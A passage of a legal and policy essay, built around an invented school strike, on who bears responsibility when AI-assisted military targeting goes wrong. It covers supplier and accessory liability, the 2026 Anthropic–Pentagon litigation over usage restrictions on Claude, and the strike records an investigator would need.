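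The article is also unclear about how much fault would make an accessory liable. It refers mostly to people who contribute knowingly, but at one point extends liability to those who "should have known" that their contributions enabled a system without proper safeguards. The official who never asked about schools might be liable under the second standard but not the first. Even if no court accepts the theory, the list of duties is useful, because a government could write regulations that require people to test, monitor and intervene, and discipline those who neglect these duties.

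### What a supplier answers for

The ICC tries individuals, not companies, so a prosecutor would have to charge particular engineers or executives. Courts have convicted suppliers before. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to concentration camps, because he knew the SS was using it to murder people. The engineers in the example knew their software made a certain kind of mistake, but they did not know of a plan to kill children and had no wish to help with one.

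A civil claim for a defective product would fit the engineers' conduct better. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The company could lose this defence because its engineers said nothing about schools.

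But the families would probably first have to overcome American law's exclusion of claims that arise from combat. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims under this exclusion, which it extended to the suppliers. This protection is probably weaker if a contractor ignored the military's instructions.

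Contracts mostly settle whether the supplier or the government bears the loss. A clause may cap the supplier's liability, disclaim any warranty of accuracy or make the government responsible for the data. The government can also agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. The victims' families are not parties to the contract, so a disclaimer does not by itself bar their claim, and it matters more as evidence. A specific warning, such as "not tested on schools", would help the supplier and make the official's position much worse. The official would learn almost nothing from a general statement that outputs may contain errors.

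### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to restrict dangerous uses in advance, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over such restrictions. According to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

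Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set one aside, writing that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation even without a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced contract terms it disliked.

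On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018.

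Neither of Anthropic's remaining restrictions would have protected the school. An officer approved the strike, so the software was not an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, and says the restrictions concern "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

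The ruling could matter more for narrower safeguards. Suppose a supplier trained its model not to mark any building without a picture taken in the past day. On the majority's reading, the government might treat that restriction as manipulation if it had not agreed to it. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know before a battle what the software won't do. The court accepted its fear that Anthropic might prevent Claude from performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary", as Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority. But a government that insists on deciding every lawful use takes on more of the responsibility when a use turns out to be unlawful. It is still fair to ask the supplier what it knew about its product's mistakes and whom it told.

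### Records an investigator needs

Almost every claim about the school depends on what the system displayed and what people did with it. An investigator would need at least the following:

- The model version and threshold. With these, engineers can run the same software again and test it on other schools. If the supplier has replaced the model and kept no copy, nobody can.
- The inputs as they stood before the strike, including the date of each picture. They show whether the system had the video of the bus.
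- The score and a copy of the screen. An officer who saw only "yes" had less reason for doubt than one who saw a score just above the threshold.
- The time spent, the files opened and the number of cases waiting. These help to separate the officer's fault from the colonel's.
- Any objection, who received it and what happened to it. This is often the only evidence that someone was aware of a risk.

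The Cove proposes a similar record for each strike based on an AI recommendation, listing the model, its confidence, the checks made and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would then review the records together. This would help reveal repeated confusion between schools and barracks, since each error might look like bad luck on its own.

Commanders may fear that such logs will be used against them, and people who expect a trial may stop writing down their doubts. But the logs also protect an officer who checked properly, or who told the colonel that the queue was too long. Missing records don't always protect a state. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference when the other side had exclusive control of the place where the evidence was.

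The American strikes on Iraq and Syria of 2 February 2024 show what happens without such records. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine learning had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes (The National, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, 2024). She also said a human checked every step involving AI (Bloomberg, *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, 2024). One strike that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. His brother says the family received no payment from the military.

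Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had caused the mistake. A military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. A log may exist that the spokesperson had not consulted, but the second answer makes the first hard to rely on. It also means that nobody outside the military can test Moore's claim about human checks for this strike.

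AI's contribution can be marked. Airwars also reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps to run Maven, has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed with the information until it reached the strike file, an investigator would at least know where to start.

At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not require. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wanted reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general had found in May that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended. A new reporting requirement would achieve little if the department no longer collected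 the data.

In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats also asked Hegseth whether AI had helped to identify the Minab school as a target and, "if so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. In the invented case, an official could answer "yes" to the question about human verification, because the officer did look at the recommendation for 70 seconds. Congress would learn more by asking which files the officer opened, how many other cases were waiting, and who else had seen the bus.
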